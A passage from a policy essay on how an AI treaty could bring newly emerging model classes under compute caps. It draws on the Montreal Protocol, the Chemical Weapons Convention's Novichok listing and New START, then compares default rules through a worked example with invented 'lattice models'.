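Commercial use is a familiar trigger in other laws. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They suggest that companies hosting AI models report downloads and queries, since the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know who uses it. In a 2024 transparency index, developers scored only 15 per cent on average for disclosing the effects of their models after release. A trigger based on use would come too late for a dangerous tool with few users, and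 late for any class that businesses already depended on. A popular but harmless app, such as one that animates family photographs, could also set it off.

The fifth possible trigger is contribution to AI research, because a class that speeds up AI research could speed up progress in every other class. Outsiders can't see this work, so auditors inside the companies would have to decide which uses of a model count as research, a skill AI Futures says they will need anyway. They could ask how much longer the same research would have taken without the model, but they might not have an answer until months after the gain. By then, the developer could have used that gain to train a successor. A loose definition of research would cause false alarms, for example by counting every world model that produced practice videos for robots.

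### Combining the triggers

None of these triggers is reliable enough to use alone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each one has a 10 per cent chance of firing in a given year if the class is harmless and a 60 per cent chance if it is dangerous. If the five triggers are independent, the error rates depend on how many have to fire:

| Triggers required | Chance of a false alarm for a harmless class | Chance of missing a dangerous class |
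|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 1% |
| Any two | 8% | 9% |
| Any three | 1% | 32% |

A low bar makes sense if the triggers only start a review, since an unnecessary review does little harm, but a higher bar is better if they start a ban. In practice the triggers wouldn't be independent, because a secretive developer could hide both its test results and its research use. The real chance of missing a dangerous class would therefore be higher than the table shows.

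### The Montreal Protocol's two procedures

Someone then has to decide what a trigger means. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has one procedure for tightening an existing limit and a slower one for adding a new chemical.

Under the consolidated text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on chemicals already on the protocol's lists. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The governments then try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries to which special terms apply and a majority of the other countries. The decision binds every member, even those that voted against it, and normally takes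 effect six months after members receive official notice.

Governments adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The early ones replaced a planned halving of chlorofluorocarbons with an almost complete phase-out by 1996 in developed countries. Governments have generally reached consensus on adjustments, but a lone objector has less power to block them because a vote is possible.

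Adding a new group of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments adopted both adjustments and an amendment at their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* explains that the adjustments bound all members. They took effect in September 1993, and the amendment took effect in June 1994.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) show why this matters for a deferral. Manufacturers adopted them in refrigerators and air conditioners to replace the restricted chemicals. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. The limit had therefore helped push industry into an uncovered class with a different danger, which is what proponents of the loophole argument expect to happen with AI.

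In 2009, island states proposed covering HFCs. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019, although the United States didn't ratify it until 2022. The amendment brought HFCs into the adjustment procedure, so governments can tighten the HFC limits without ratifying another amendment.

An AI treaty could use the faster procedure by listing immature classes from the start. World models might begin with a ceiling that nobody would reach for years, and governments could later vote to lower it. The EU's delegated acts can't do this for a class outside the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model. A list works less well for methods that nobody has invented. Chemists can identify a substance by its formula, but an AI treaty would need a final entry such as "all other trained systems" to cover them.

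### How Novichok joined the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members change its lists of controlled chemicals without ratification. The convention's Executive Council, a smaller elected body, can recommend a technical change, which becomes binding on all members if none objects within 90 days. If a member objects, a conference of all the members decides, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus.

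*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces the first use of this procedure to change the lists. The lists took effect in April 1997 and did not change until June 2020. Published accounts had long claimed that Soviet scientists had worked on the Novichoks, a family of nerve agents more toxic than those on the list. The convention's members acted only after Sergei Skripal was poisoned in March 2018 and a second incident that June killed a person.

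The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks that October, according to *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a decision by the OPCW, which carries out the convention. Britain had accused Russia of involvement in the attack, which Russia denied. Russia submitted its own proposal to change the list. The members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, after what the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* calls "months of wrangling". The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the official notice, according to Costanzi Research.

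Listing the Novichoks took just under 20 months from the first proposal, which is fairly quick for 193 countries that included both the accuser and the accused. An attack prompted the listing, after published warnings had led to no change. Listing added strict duties to declare the agents and accept inspections, but using them as weapons was already illegal, so the delay did less damage than it might have. A deferred AI class would have no such protection unless the AI treaty also banned its harmful uses from the beginning.

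### New START and Russia's new weapons

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. A new missile that met the treaty's definitions counted towards the limits automatically. For weapons outside those definitions, the treaty only let either country raise the matter in a joint commission if it believed that a "new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging" (Article V, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

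The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that this clause was included only for emphasis, because either country could already put a question on the commission's agenda. In a dispute over a new long-range weapon without a nuclear warhead, the country deploying it would have to try to resolve the matter in the commission, but would not have to delay deployment in the meantime.

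In March 2018, President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, which tested the clause. *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems* (Melamed and Rusten, 2019) examines six new Russian weapons. The treaty covered Sarmat, a large intercontinental missile, and Avangard, a steerable glider, because Russia planned to put Avangard on missiles that already counted under the treaty. Two others had ranges too short for the treaty to cover. The last two, a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon and a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik, were designed for intercontinental distances but didn't fit any of the treaty's definitions. Both governments would have had to agree before the treaty could cover them.

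The governments never announced such an agreement. In February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension it allowed. Melamed and Rusten had supported an extension partly because it would keep the commission available to discuss the two weapons. But Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Putin said Russia had successfully tested both weapons in late October 2025.

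New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the United States was silent on the offer that month (Devyatkin, 2026). Five months later, *Signal and Substance* (Papastergiou, 2026) still treated an independently confirmed test of Poseidon or Burevestnik as a future event. The gap in coverage therefore had little practical effect while the treaty lasted, mainly because the weapons took so long to develop, but an AI class could mature much faster.

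A future treaty could name a weapon in advance. Acton and Vaddi suggest that the two countries agree to count long-range, nuclear-armed glide missiles launched from the sea, so that the commission would not have to settle the question after one appeared.

### Which procedure would suit AI?

| Procedure | Decision needed | Countries bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote with majorities in both groups | All members | Adopted November 1992, in force September 1993 |
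| Montreal Protocol, amendment | Adoption, then ratification | Those that ratify | HFCs: adopted October 2016, in force January 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical change | No objection within 90 days, or a decision by all members | All members | Novichoks: proposed October 2018, in force June 2020 |
| New START, new kinds of arm | Agreement of both countries | None without agreement | Poseidon: presented March 2018, no announced agreement by February 2026 |

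The Montreal Protocol's voting rule would be hard to transfer to an AI treaty led by the United States and China, because neither is likely to let other countries outvote it on such an important technology. The chemical convention's rule of treating silence as consent is more promising, because a government that wanted to protect its own companies would have to object openly and give some reason.

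The governments could also leave the factual findings to experts and keep the decision about coverage for themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel meet regularly to revise compute thresholds. In an AI treaty, a similar panel could certify that a trigger had fired, which would start the 90-day period. A government could still refuse to cover the class, but it couldn't prevent the review by disputing the measurements. The draft treaty's 30-day emergency changes could address dangers too urgent to wait that long.

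Under a national law, a regulator could decide alone, but the law would still need to give the regulator access to the companies' figures and specify what happens if it doesn't act.

### What happens if nobody agrees

A deferral needs a default in case the review produces no decision. If the class stays exempt by default, any government that benefits from the exemption can keep it by refusing to agree, but if the cap applies by default, a rival government can stop the research in the same way.

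The default also affects how much evidence the reviewers get. A developer that will stay exempt by default has a reason to withhold bad test results. If the cap will apply by default, the developer needs good results to avoid it, so it will probably pay for tests and ask for an early review. It may also choose the tests that make its models look safest, so officials would need to run some of their own.

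Setting a date is not enough if the text sets the wrong default or lawmakers can easily move the date. The SALT II Protocol's limits on cruise missiles would have ended on their expiry date whether or not a replacement was ready. The US Congress repeatedly postponed the end of its ban on spaceflight rules.

### Three reviews of an invented class

Suppose a new class of models, called lattice models, can plan and run laboratory experiments. The cap on covered models is 10²⁴ FLOP, but lattice models are exempt until the first of three annual reviews. On a shared test, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points to a lattice model's score. A model becomes dangerous at 75 points, though nobody knows this. Two governments must agree on any decision, and they disagree at each review.

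By the first review, the largest lattice model has used 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 40. Developers then make these plans:

- In the second year, they want to train four models above 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest would use 10²⁵ FLOP and score 60, so all four would be harmless.
- In the third year, they want to train ten more. Eight would use no more than 10²⁵ FLOP and be harmless. Two would use 10²⁶ FLOP, score 80 and be dangerous.

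The table compares the two simple defaults with a third, which limits training runs in the class to the size of the largest one so far once a model scores 50. Each score is the best model's score at that review.

| | Class stays free | Class comes under the cap | Freeze after a score of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 40 points; no limit | 40 points; limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | 40 points; no limit |
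| Second year | Four harmless models trained | Four harmless models blocked | Four harmless models trained |
| Second review | 60 points; no limit | 40 points; limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | 60 points; limit of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Third year | Eight harmless and two dangerous models trained | Eight harmless and two dangerous models blocked | Eight harmless models trained, two dangerous ones blocked |
| Third review | 80 points; no limit | 40 points; limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | 60 points; limit of 10²⁵ FLOP |

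If the class stays free, the governments get good evidence but allow two dangerous models. They might finally agree to a limit at the third review, but by then people may have copied both models. The free default fails here because the governments couldn't act on the evidence at the second review, though it was strong enough to forecast the danger.

If the class comes under the cap by default, nobody trains a dangerous model, but developers lose twelve harmless ones. Reviewers see the same score of 40 every year, so they never learn whether the limit was necessary. This default is still better than leaving the class uncapped if one dangerous model would do more harm than six harmless models are worth. If lattice models never became dangerous at any size, leaving the class uncapped by default would cause no errors, while the cap would block fourteen harmless models without preventing any harm.

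The freeze works without error in this example, but the example's assumptions are favourable. The trend is smooth, the test works, and developers increase their compute only tenfold a year. If the danger began at 55 points, someone would train a dangerous model in the second year, before the freeze started. If the test couldn't score lattice models at all, the freeze would never start. A drafter could prevent this by having the freeze also start if there is no valid test after one year.

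Better methods would weaken both limits. If the compute needed for a given score fell threefold each year, a model trained at a fixed limit would gain about 9.5 points a year. Lattice models would then become dangerous about 3.7 years after the first review under the cap, or about 19 months after the second review under the freeze. The governments would have to keep testing the class and lower the limit as methods improved.

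Officials could reduce the cap's biggest weakness by allowing one supervised run above it each year. The developer would train the model in a monitored facility, give the results to the reviewers and not release the model. In the example, if the run used 10²⁵ FLOP, reviewers would see a score of 60 instead of 40 at the second review, which is enough to reveal the trend before anyone trained a dangerous model.
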